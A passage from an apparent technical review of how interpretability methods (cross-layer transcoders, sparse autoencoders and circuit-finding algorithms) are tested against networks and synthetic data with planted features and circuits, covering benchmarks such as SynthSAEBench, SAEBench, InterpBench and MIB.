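where c is a constant and W joins together all the vectors that the latent writes, one for each layer. Joining N vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length √N. A latent that writes to 16 layers therefore has a W only four times as long as that of a latent that writes to one.

The tanh reduces the difference further. Suppose c × ‖W‖ × a is 2 for a latent that writes to one layer. Its penalty is then tanh(2), or 0.964. The shortcut, in which the same latent also writes to a second layer, raises the penalty to tanh(2.83), or 0.993, an increase of 0.029. The faithful solution, which activates a separate latent in the second layer, adds another 0.964 instead, 33 times as much.

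The shortcut may require a much larger transcoder, since shallow networks often need many more neurons than deeper ones to do the same work. A lookup table is unusually easy for the Boolean network because it has only 16 inputs. With ten XORs instead of two, the original design would need 21 neurons, but a table with one latent for each true combination would need 1,024. The researchers accept that this may make lookup tables impractical in larger settings. However, the penalty depends on how many latents are active at once, not on how many exist, so a large dictionary can still hold a large table.

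They suggest several repairs but had not tested them. One is to add up the lengths of a latent's output vectors, so that writing to N layers counts as N instead of √N. A practitioner who tried something similar on Qwen 3 models reported little difference in how the active latents were spread over the layers. That is not surprising if the tanh has already levelled off. In the example above, the change would raise the shortcut's penalty only from 0.993 to 0.999.

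Another suggestion is to let each latent write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would cut the number of output matrices from 3,240 to about 400, and training would take much less compute. The limit would prevent the longest shortcuts, but it wouldn't help with the Boolean network, whose two layers fit within any useful limit.

### Signs of the same problem in language models

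If the loss encourages shortcuts, CLTs trained on language models should have disproportionately many active features in the early layers. To test this, the researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with otherwise matching setups. The CLT's L0 was often more than three times as high in the first layer as in later layers. The per-layer transcoders had similar L0 across layers, so the CLT's pattern does not simply reflect the model's activations.

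They also traced which latents contributed to the predictions of Gemma 2 2B, a larger model. The contributions built up steadily from layer to layer with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of them came from the first two layers with a CLT.

Both patterns are consistent with skipped steps, but a CLT should also produce them when it works as intended. If a feature appears early and persists through ten layers, the CLT is supposed to represent it once, at the start. The overall counts don't show whether a latent is doing this or skipping nine layers of real computation.

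Shabalin and Piotrowski also report that, in two publicly available CLTs, the latents that wrote more to later layers resembled individual neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. This evidence has the same weakness, because a latent that correctly captured a feature spread over several layers would not resemble any single neuron either.

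Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT licence, a standard software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". Using per-layer transcoders, the researchers found two groups of latents that contribute to this prediction. One promotes forms of the word "sell". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. On this account, the model combines general grammar with some memorised information about the licence.

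The grammar latents do not seem to be specific to the licence. They were active on 11 of 20 newly generated prompts containing lists of verbs and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

The researchers found no counterpart to these latents in the CLT. Its latents for "sell" connected mostly to latents in the first two layers, which identified particular words or were always active. Someone with only the CLT would conclude that the model had memorised the whole phrase and was not using grammar.

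The intervention makes the grammar account more plausible, since it changed the real model's output in the expected way. But an intervention can also steer a model along a direction that the model does not normally use for the task. The two sets of transcoders also came from different groups and differ in more than their architecture. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT could be right and that the per-layer transcoders could be showing an intermediate step that the model does not compute. No one knows how the model actually processes this phrase, so the disagreement shows only that at least one account is incomplete.

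### Whether the route matters if the output is right

When the Boolean experiment appeared online, readers raised two objections. One was that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions about new inputs. Georg Lange, one of the researchers, replied that this standard is too weak, because two programs can give the same output for every input and still work differently. For example, one program might multiply numbers by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school.

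The other objection was that the network's use of two layers may not matter if a single layer of latents reconstructs everything perfectly. Lange answered that the real circuit has two separate steps, so a one-layer account can't be faithful even if its reconstruction is perfect.

Lange is right that matching outputs and matching mechanisms are different standards. In the Boolean network, though, we do not have to choose between them, because the lookup table also gives wrong outputs on new inputs. A simplified version of the lookup table has four latents, one for each true combination. The latent for (1, −1, 1, −1) computes ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), and the others differ only in the signs of a, b, c and d. Their outputs add up to the right answer on all 16 training inputs. The table below compares this lookup table with the network on two of those inputs and in two new situations.

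| Situation | e, f, g, h | Network's output | Lookup table's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input (1, −1, 1, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input (2, −1, 1, 1) | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Input (1, −1, 1, −1), with e set to 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |

On the input (2, −1, 1, 1), c and d are equal, so one of the XORs is false and the correct answer is 0. The network outputs 1, because e is 2 and the second layer only tests whether the total exceeds 1. The lookup table outputs 0, so it doesn't describe the network faithfully. A faithful decomposition has to reproduce the network's mistakes, including unintended ones.

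Any one-layer account of this network must fail somewhere outside the 16 inputs, because a single layer of ReLU latents can't reproduce the way the network's output bends. Each latent bends the output by the same amount all along the straight boundary where it switches on, while the network's second-layer neuron bends it along a boundary that turns corners.

Failure on a new input is therefore strong evidence of a wrong mechanism. Success is less conclusive, since Lange's two multiplication programs would both pass every such test. Telling them apart would require changing a calculation halfway through, as in the last row of the table. Setting e to 0 changes the network's answer but not the lookup table's, which doesn't depend on e.

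Ameisen and colleagues ran this kind of test on an 18-layer language model and its CLT replacement. One layer after a change, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably from layer to layer. The researchers suspect that part of this growth comes from treating the model's normalisation steps as fixed, which would distort the size of the effects even if the CLT's mechanisms were right.

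## Synthetic data with planted features: testing sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder works only on activation vectors, so researchers can test one without a neural network. They choose a set of directions to serve as the true features. To make each data point, they switch on a few of these features at random, give each a strength, and add them up. Repeating this millions of times produces data of the same form as a network's activations in superposition. They then train an autoencoder on the sums alone and compare the directions in its dictionary with the planted ones.

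Suppose two of the planted directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If the first is active with strength 1 and the second with strength 2, the sum is (2.2, 1.6). An autoencoder could reconstruct this vector just as well from (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strengths of 2.2 and 1.6. Only the pattern across many vectors gives a reason to prefer the planted pair.

The ground truth is very reliable because the researchers specify it before training anything, instead of inferring it from learned weights as they did for the compressed-computation network.

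### Good reconstruction without the features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions. Each feature was active on 0.625 per cent of inputs, so an average of 20 were active at a time. They set their autoencoders to match the data, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20.

They tested four architectures, which differ mainly in how they keep most latents switched off. TopK keeps the 20 strongest latents on each input. BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 per input over a batch, so the number varies by input. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and switches the latent off below it. Matryoshka autoencoders have nested dictionaries. A small first group of latents is trained to reconstruct the input as well as it can alone, a larger group that includes the first is trained to do the same,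 and so on.

BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka each explained about 67 per cent of the variance, which researchers would normally consider reasonably good, but they recovered almost none of the planted features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them.

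In a second version, the most common feature appeared in about 1 in 16 inputs and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. All four architectures explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

With frequencies spread this way, the most common 9 per cent of features account for roughly 59 per cent of all feature activity, so much of the explained variance could have come from features that the autoencoders did find. This makes the second result weaker evidence against the autoencoders than it seems, but it does not explain the first result.

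A rough calculation suggests why the loss penalises a wrong dictionary so lightly. Suppose 20 features are active, each with strength 1. Measuring their sum along an active feature's direction gives about 1, while measuring it along an inactive feature's direction gives a random number, typically around 0.45 in size, because of interference. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features will exceed 1 by chance. An autoencoder with exactly the right directions would therefore still switch on many wrong latents, and its reconstruction would suffer. This is consistent with a theoretical result in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) that a linear readout that works for every combination of active features needs a number of dimensions nearly quadratic in how many are active.

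Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active features for every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. This is plausible, but the gap between TopK's and BatchTopK's results is surprisingly large for such similar methods. Either BatchTopK's loss is at least as low for some wrong dictionary, or its training got stuck before reaching the right one. To find out which, someone could start a BatchTopK autoencoder at the planted directions and check whether training moves it away.

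They also call TopK's advantage an artifact of the simple setup, because on a language model TopK scored little better than versions of itself with parts frozen at random values. That conclusion seems too strong, because the paper itself argues that the scores used on language models cannot confirm that features were recovered. The same scores therefore cannot show that TopK's advantage disappears on language models.

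### Absorption

The features in this experiment switch on independently, whereas many real properties depend on each other. For example, any token that is the word "short" also starts with S. When one feature implies another, an autoencoder can lower its loss by learning the wrong features.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) planted four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained an autoencoder with four latents. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then changed one pair so that a parent feature was active on 25 per cent of inputs and its child on 5 per cent, only when the parent was also active.

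The correct solution uses two latents whenever the child feature is present, but the autoencoder used only one. Its child latent added both the parent and child directions, and its parent latent stayed off in those cases. The researchers call this feature absorption.

| | Correct solution | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents on the 20% of inputs with the parent alone | 1 | 1 |
| Active latents on the 5% of inputs with both | 2 | 1 |
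| L0 for this pair | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Share of the parent's occurrences that its latent detects | 100% | 80% |

Absorption has a lower loss than the correct solution because it reconstructs the data just as well with fewer latents, so better optimisation would not help.

The researchers found the same pattern in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. One latent appeared to detect words that start with S, but it did not respond to "short". Instead, a latent for the word "short" activated and contributed some of the "starts with S" direction. Examining only the inputs that activate the first latent would not reveal this failure.

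### Hedging

Absorption requires enough latents for both features. If there are too few, a different error reduces the training loss. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an autoencoder with a single latent on two perpendicular features. The first was active on 25 per cent of inputs, and the second was active on a fifth of those inputs and no others.

The latent pointed mostly along the first feature, with about a quarter as much of the second mixed in, although ideally it would represent only the first. This mixing lowers the error. If we ignore the bias terms and use the same direction to read and write, the error is lowest with 0.24 of the second feature for each unit of the first.

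| Input | Share of inputs | Squared error, first feature only | Squared error, best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature alone | 20% | 0 | 0.05 |
| Both features | 5% | 1 | 0.55 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.050 | 0.038 |

The mixture adds a small error on common inputs but greatly reduces the error on rare ones, so the average error falls by about a quarter. A stronger sparsity penalty does not help here, because the second feature never appears without the first, so mixing it in does not make the latent fire more often. When two features tend not to appear together, the latent mixes in a negative amount of the second instead.

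In this example, the latent still has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true feature. But in a language model, a latent might mix in many features. If it contained the true feature plus 0.2 of each of 20 others, all perpendicular, its similarity to the true feature would fall to about 0.75.

Enlarging the dictionary reduces hedging, which reconstruction causes, but worsens absorption, which sparsity causes. Matryoshka autoencoders were a response to absorption. Their first group of latents has to reconstruct the input without the others, so a parent latent in that group must still fire when a child latent outside it is active. In a toy model with planted parents and children, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that this design recovered the true features, while an ordinary autoencoder mixed parents with children. However, the first group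 hedges because it is in effect a very narrow autoencoder.

Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two errors cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, giving the inner group a quarter of the normal weight in the loss produced a nearly perfect result. They warn that a single weight cannot always balance every feature, and choosing the weight was easy only because they knew the planted features.

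### SynthSAEBench

Small examples like these can expose a problem without showing how much it matters among thousands of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a much larger test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active at once. Some features are far more common than others. The test arranges 10,880 of them into 128 trees. Within a tree, a child can be active only when its parent is, and at most one child of the same parent can be active at a time. Weak correlations also link features across the whole collection.

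The recommended autoencoder is deliberately limited to 4,096 latents, because autoencoders for language models almost certainly have fewer latents than the models have features. An autoencoder could still get a perfect score by representing 4,096 features cleanly and leaving out the rest.

Three scores compare the autoencoder with the planted features. For the matched correlation, an algorithm pairs each latent with a different feature so as to make the total similarity as large as possible, and the score is the average cosine similarity of the pairs, ignoring sign. Uniqueness takes the feature most similar to each latent and divides the number of different features on this list by the number of latents. F1 treats each latent as a detector for its most similar feature. It combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) with recall (how often the latent fires when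 the feature is present):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Score | Degenerate outcome it catches | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Matched correlation | Directions that reconstruct well but match no feature; heavy mixing | Right directions that switch on at the wrong times |
| Uniqueness | Many latents that duplicate a few common features | Random directions |
| F1 | Absorption; latents that are nearly always on | Mild hedging |

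The scores are much more useful together than alone. Random directions would score about 0.88 on uniqueness in this benchmark, because 4,096 random choices from 16,384 features rarely coincide, but only about 0.15 on matched correlation. In the absorption example, the parent latent points in exactly the right direction, so the fault shows only in its F1 score, which is 0.89 (precision 1, recall 0.8). Matched correlation is stricter than the mean max cosine similarity used on the toy networks, because no latent can count as the match for two features.

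Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five architectures with L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best matched correlation and F1, despite reconstructing poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU had similar results on every score. Matching Pursuit, which chooses its latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction but did badly on matched correlation and F1. When the researchers varied the strength of the correlations, the depth of the trees and the frequency of the features, Matryoshka still led on the quality of the latents and Matching Pursuit on reconstruction.

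The autoencoders' best F1 was only about 0.88. Raising L0 improved recall but lowered precision, and no setting brought both close to perfect. By comparison, simple linear classifiers trained with the correct labels had an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained information that a linear readout could use but the autoencoders failed to extract.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on this benchmark. They measured recovery by mean max cosine similarity.

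| Architecture | Explained variance, 20 latents active | Recovery, 20 active | Explained variance, 100 active | Recovery, 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK kept its advantage when the features were correlated, which is further reason to doubt that the advantage is just an artifact. With 20 latents active, explained variance ranks the architectures correctly by feature recovery. But the amount of variance explained is still a poor guide to how well a given model recovers the features. TopK with 20 active latents recovers them considerably better than BatchTopK with 100, although the two explain almost the same share of the variance.

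Matryoshka comes last in this table but first in the original benchmark results. The two groups used different recovery scores and training settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had also modified the Matryoshka training loss to revive latents that had stopped firing, which they found improved the results. Whether one architecture appears to find features better than another may therefore depend heavily on how each was trained.

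### Reconstructing from overlap

Matching Pursuit shows how an autoencoder can exploit superposition. It selects the latent whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder until it has selected as many latents as it is allowed. An ordinary autoencoder selects all its latents at once from the original activation, so it cannot use later choices to correct earlier errors.

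Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features. As the overlap grew, all the architectures except Matching Pursuit reconstructed less well, which is expected if interference makes features harder to detect. Matching Pursuit reconstructed better, but its matched correlation and F1 fell.

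We can estimate how well a step-by-step search could reconstruct a vector with no knowledge of the features by giving it a dictionary of random directions. With 4,096 directions in 256 dimensions, the best match for an arbitrary vector captures about 5 per cent of its squared length, and 25 steps capture roughly three-quarters. In 1,536 dimensions, each step captures less than 1 per cent, and 25 steps capture only about a fifth. So when the directions are crowded together, a good search can reconstruct almost any vector from almost any dictionary, and training for accurate reconstruction does little to favour the right one.

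Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest this may be why simple linear encoders have been hard to beat in practice. A linear encoder's limits make it worse at choosing latents, but they also prevent it from compensating for a bad dictionary with a good search.

### Which benchmark scores track the planted features

Nobody can compute matched correlation or F1 for a language model, so researchers rely on indirect scores, and SAEBench is the standard collection of them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested three of these scores on autoencoders whose true quality he could calculate.

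Sparse probing selects a few latents and trains a small classifier on them to detect a concept. A high score means the concept is concentrated in those latents. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the N latents whose removal most harms a classifier for one category, such as a profession, and measures whether classifiers for related categories stay accurate. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. It then switches off the N latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

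For the synthetic versions, Chanin replaced the professions and other concepts with planted features. He trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, using five architectures at seven levels of L0, and compared their ranking on each score with their true ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Score and setting | Correlation with matched correlation | Correlation with F1 |
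|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

The sparse probing figures are for detecting single features that the autoencoders had room to represent. Sparse probing tracks matched correlation fairly well, and with 16 latents it does so more closely on concepts that combine several features, where the correlation between the two reaches 0.82 to 0.87. It tracks F1 less well because the classifier sets its own threshold, so probing does not penalise a latent that fires too often. Probing accuracy also saturates. With 16 latents, nearly every trained autoencoder detected single features with more than 99 per cent accuracy, although their matched correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

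TPP is close to useless at its standard setting of N = 10. SCR looks better at that setting, but it ranked an ideal autoencoder, which Chanin built from the true directions and exact feature strengths, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. At N = 500, better autoencoders generally got lower scores. On three variants of the synthetic data, SCR's correlation with true quality at the standard setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. These figures are rough because each variant had only five trained autoencoders.

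Chanin recommends abandoning both TPP and SCR, based on evidence from a real language model as well as synthetic data. With N = 500, both scores fell as autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B, as if training were making the autoencoders worse. Flaws in the scores may also explain why they disagreed in the hedging experiments, where Chanin and colleagues used both to choose the weights in their Matryoshka loss. They had expected the scores to agree and could not explain the disagreement.

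Two other popular scores could not be part of the synthetic test because they need real text. One asks a language model to describe each latent in words and checks whether the description predicts when the latent fires. The other, RAVEL, edits facts in a language model by changing latents. Chanin instead took an existing autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent fired as before but wrote another latent's direction. The description score stayed at 0.790 and the sparse probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857, but RAVEL's main score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. The description and probing scores use only the encoder, so an autoencoder can do well on both even if every latent has the wrong decoder direction.

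### How far the results carry over

All these tests assume, as sparse autoencoders do, that features are sparse linear directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore present SynthSAEBench as a minimum standard. A failure on these tests has to come from the autoencoder or its training, whereas a failure on a language model could also occur because the model's features are not linear directions.

The argument works only if the synthetic data is no harder than real activations in other respects. The experiment with 3,200 features may not meet this condition, because it uses only 100 dimensions. Real language models have far more, which reduces interference, although Korznikov and colleagues say that a more realistic setting would only increase the difficulty because real features are correlated. By the same rough calculation as before, typical interference is about 0.45 of a feature's strength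 in their data and 0.21 in SynthSAEBench. The failures on SynthSAEBench are better evidence because interference is lower there and because its designers chose the amount of overlap to resemble that of a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

Success is harder to interpret, because an architecture could recover every planted feature and still fail on a real model for any of several reasons. Some features of a language model may lie on curved surfaces instead of along single directions, and no one knows how many features there are, how strongly they are correlated or how deep their hierarchies go. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that real networks may also contain structure that nobody has thought to include in synthetic data.

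Planted features also cannot test whether a decomposition describes a computation, because no network uses the synthetic activations. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features, from saying that a feature is present in the activations up to explaining what the network does with it. To support a claim near the top, a researcher has to change the feature and measure the effect on the network's behaviour.

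## Networks with planted circuits

Researchers can plant a whole computation in a network, instead of a set of features, by setting the weights manually, as with the small Boolean network. This is slow and produces few test cases. They can also compile a program into weights or train a network to follow a program step by step.

The known computation is a circuit whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge means that one node uses what an earlier node wrote to the residual stream. Most of the methods tested on these networks select a circuit from the existing nodes and edges, whereas sparse autoencoders and parameter methods construct new parts. Selecting a circuit has the same kind of trivial solution, because the whole network is also a circuit and always gives the right output.

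### Compiling a program

*Tracr* (2023) introduces a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLPs can do. One program, for example, computes at each position the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The compiler assigns each operation to a node, so the circuit is known exactly.

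The resulting networks are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*. A method could do well on them just by discarding whatever is zero. *Tracr* acknowledges this lack of realism and describes it as unlikely that anyone will ever compile a full language model.

### Training a circuit into a network

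Interchange intervention training, from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), sets a network's weights by gradient descent. Researchers assign each variable in the program to one or more nodes of an untrained network. They then apply the same interchange intervention to the program and the network: they run each on a base input, but replace a variable's value with the one it takes on a source input. Training penalises any difference between the two outputs.

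The flaw is that nothing tests the nodes outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that should compute 3x + 2 using one of its three nodes. Suppose the nodes compute 3x + 2, x and −x, and the output is their sum. If the network runs on the input 1 but the first node is given the value it would have on the input 4, the output is 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the program predicts. The network passes every test of this kind. But making the same swap at the second node changes the output from 5 to 8, because the second and third nodes no longer cancel. The planted circuit is therefore not a complete description of the network.

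This happened in practice when Gupta and colleagues trained networks this way on 16 tasks. Several nodes outside the planted circuits had large effects on the output, so a method that correctly reported those nodes would have been marked wrong.

Their strict version adds a penalty for such nodes. For each pair of inputs, training goes through three steps:

1. Choose a variable in the program, swap in its value from s in both the program and the network, and penalise any difference between the outputs.
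2. Choose a node outside the circuit, swap in its activation from s, and penalise any difference between the network's output and the correct answer for b.
3. Run the network on b without any swaps and penalise errors.

The second step is new. In the example, it would penalise the output of 8, because the correct answer is still 5. Gupta and colleagues gave the first and third penalties a weight of 1 and the second a weight between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. They trained their 16 main networks until all the swaps gave the required output on held-out data. In a further test, swapping a node outside the circuit changed the output on at most 9 per cent of inputs, and in most of the networks it almost never did.

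Testing one outside node at a time may miss nodes that do some of the circuit's work. Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, suspected that two unused heads could duplicate some of this work while a later layer used only the head that had not been swapped. They therefore swapped a random half of the unused nodes together, much as SPD removes unimportant subcomponents in random combinations. Gupta and colleagues adopted this change for 69 later networks.

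Even under the strict loss, a node outside the circuit can contribute a constant, because swapping a constant for itself changes nothing. Setting the node to zero removes the constant. In a network that tracks opening and closing brackets, zeroing a typical outside node changed the output on 75 per cent of inputs. Gupta and colleagues concede that their circuits may not be entirely true, but add that researchers widely regard zeroing as unreliable. The planted circuit is best understood as a true account of what happens when activations are swapped between inputs.

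### How many circuits there are

InterpBench, the resulting collection, has 86 networks. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a compiled program. The other implements a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for how GPT-2 small identifies who receives an object in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The weights in InterpBench are much more realistic than compiled ones. On one task, the InterpBench network's weights diverged from those of an ordinarily trained network by 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled network's.

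The collection is less varied than its size suggests. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) examined 84 of the networks and discarded 48 whose circuits duplicated those of 8 they kept. They also found one defective network. When they tried to add 30 networks using the same training procedure, 21 failed to reproduce their programs' behaviour, so planting a circuit is still far from routine. Anders and Garriga-Alonso had also found that some of the original tasks did not work as intended and that others required only memorisation.

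Each of these networks does only one task, so there is little need for its nodes to serve several purposes. Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained networks in which several circuits share an MLP. For instance, one circuit checks whether brackets balance and another removes repeated letters. A token at the start of the input indicates which task to do. They hoped this would produce polysemantic neurons but ran out of time to check.

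### Scoring the whole network

When the true circuit is known, we can check for false positives by calculating precision and recall for edges. In Tan and colleagues' 16 test networks, treating the whole network as the circuit gave a recall of 1, because it includes every true edge, but a median precision of 0.057, because most of its edges are not in the true circuit.

Most methods give each edge a score, and the researcher decides how many edges to keep. To avoid depending on that choice, benchmarks often report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A method that gives every edge the same score, and so can only accept or reject the whole network, gets 0.5.

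A method can have a high AUROC and still recover a poor circuit. Suppose a network has 262 edges, of which 15 are true, and a method ranks 12 false edges above all the true ones. Its AUROC is 0.95, because it ranks the other 235 false edges below all the true ones. But if we keep the top 15 edges, only 3 of them are true.

For language models, nobody can count false edges. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*, instead measures how much of the model's behaviour a circuit C recovers:

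f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to the answer for an altered input, N is the whole network, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component swapped. The whole network always scores 1, so the benchmark computes f at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the resulting curve and the line f = 1, so a lower CMD is better.

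The benchmark also scores random circuits of the same sizes. If circuits containing up to half the edges recover nothing, and the whole network recovers everything, joining the points with straight lines gives a CMD of

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × ½ = 0.75

Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75 on the language models, so they recovered almost nothing before the last step. The best methods scored 0.01 to 0.03 on the sentences about Mary and John.

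The opposite trivial solution is an empty circuit. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) reports that replacing components with their average activations gave circuits of length zero for addition and multiplication in a model that fits equations to data, and it excludes these results. In Mueller and colleagues' formula, an empty circuit scores zero by definition.

### Finding the planted edges

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on their main 16 networks. ACDC goes through the edges one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all the edges at once from gradients, and EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging gradients over several steps. Subnetwork probing learns which nodes can be switched off, and another version does the same for edges. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no statistically significant difference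 between them, and plain EAP did badly.

Tan and colleagues reran all five in 2026 and added two methods. Graph Circuit Learning trains a neural network on known circuits and applies it to new cases, while their version of PGExplainer learns to score edges without training on any known circuits. Precision and recall in this table are for circuits no larger than the true one. The CMD figures are means and the rest are medians.

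| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.168 |
| Graph Circuit Learning | 0.945 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.179 |
| PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.105 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.047 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.848 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.138 |

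Even the best methods recovered little more than half of the true edges when they could not report any others. Edge-based subnetwork probing had the second-best CMD but nearly the worst AUROC, so its circuits reproduced the output while relying on many edges outside the planted circuit. Someone working with a language model, where only the CMD is available, would rank it above EAP-IG.

The rankings are not very stable. EAP went from clearly worst in 2024 to a close third. When Tan and colleagues computed AUROC from ten fixed circuit sizes instead of every possible cut-off, EAP-IG came first and PGExplainer second.

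Mueller and colleagues included one planted network in their benchmark, trained on the sentences about Mary and John. A variant of EAP-IG had the best AUROC, 0.81. Measuring each edge's effect exactly, by swapping it, gave only 0.28, although the same method had one of the best CMDs on GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and that the effects of single edges may not predict what happens when many change together. Random scores got 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so results from a single network are probably quite noisy.

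Later work has concentrated on the language models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new circuit-finding methods from three teams. Several improved on the earlier scores, though none was clearly the best, and the published comparison gives no planted-network scores for any of them. *CircuitKIT* (2026) has since put thirteen circuit-finding algorithms and matched baselines into one library, which should make broader comparisons easier.

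### The whole vector as a feature

The benchmark's second part tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable, such as the continent a city is in. A method selects candidate features of an activation vector, and the benchmark checks them with interchange interventions.

The trivial solution is to swap the entire vector, which transfers the variable along with everything else. The benchmark counters this with cases where the answer should stay the same. For example, swapping the continent should not change the answer to a question about the city's language. On the continent variable in Gemma 2 2B, swapping the whole vector was right 48 per cent of the time, averaged over layers. Sparse autoencoder latents scored 64 per cent and ordinary neurons 66 per cent. A method that learned directions for this variable scored 75 per cent.

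In this comparison, sparse autoencoders were no better than neurons on most of the tasks. However, nobody planted these variables, so a method may score badly because the model lacks the variable. All the methods did badly at finding a "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition, and Mueller and colleagues allow that the models may not have one. High scores can also mislead. In the shared task, nonlinear methods raised the continent score on Llama 3.1 8B from 75 to about 84 per cent, but Arad and colleagues warn that such methods might learn the variable themselves rather than find it in the model, as unrestricted alignment maps can.

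### Cleaner than ordinary networks

Gupta and colleagues regard InterpBench as a minimum standard, like SynthSAEBench. The same caveat applies, because training the networks can introduce difficulties of its own. They found that gradients in their networks were unusually small, perhaps because they had trained them to perfect accuracy, and suggested that this was one reason some gradient-based methods did badly. Those methods might not do badly on an ordinary network.

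Success on planted circuits is even less likely to carry over to ordinary networks, since planted circuits have much sharper boundaries. In the InterpBench network for the sentences about Mary and John, swapping a node in the circuit changed the answer on 48 to 100 per cent of inputs, while swapping one outside it did so on at most 0.1 per cent. Gupta and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-2 small, using the circuit from Wang and colleagues. Nodes in that circuit had an average effect of 2.8 per cent, compared with 0.9 per cent for those outside it, and some nodes outside had larger effects than some inside. These averages exclude the first MLP, which had an effect of 99.9 per cent but which Wang and colleagues did not study. The published circuit may be incomplete, or GPT-2 small may have no sharp boundary.

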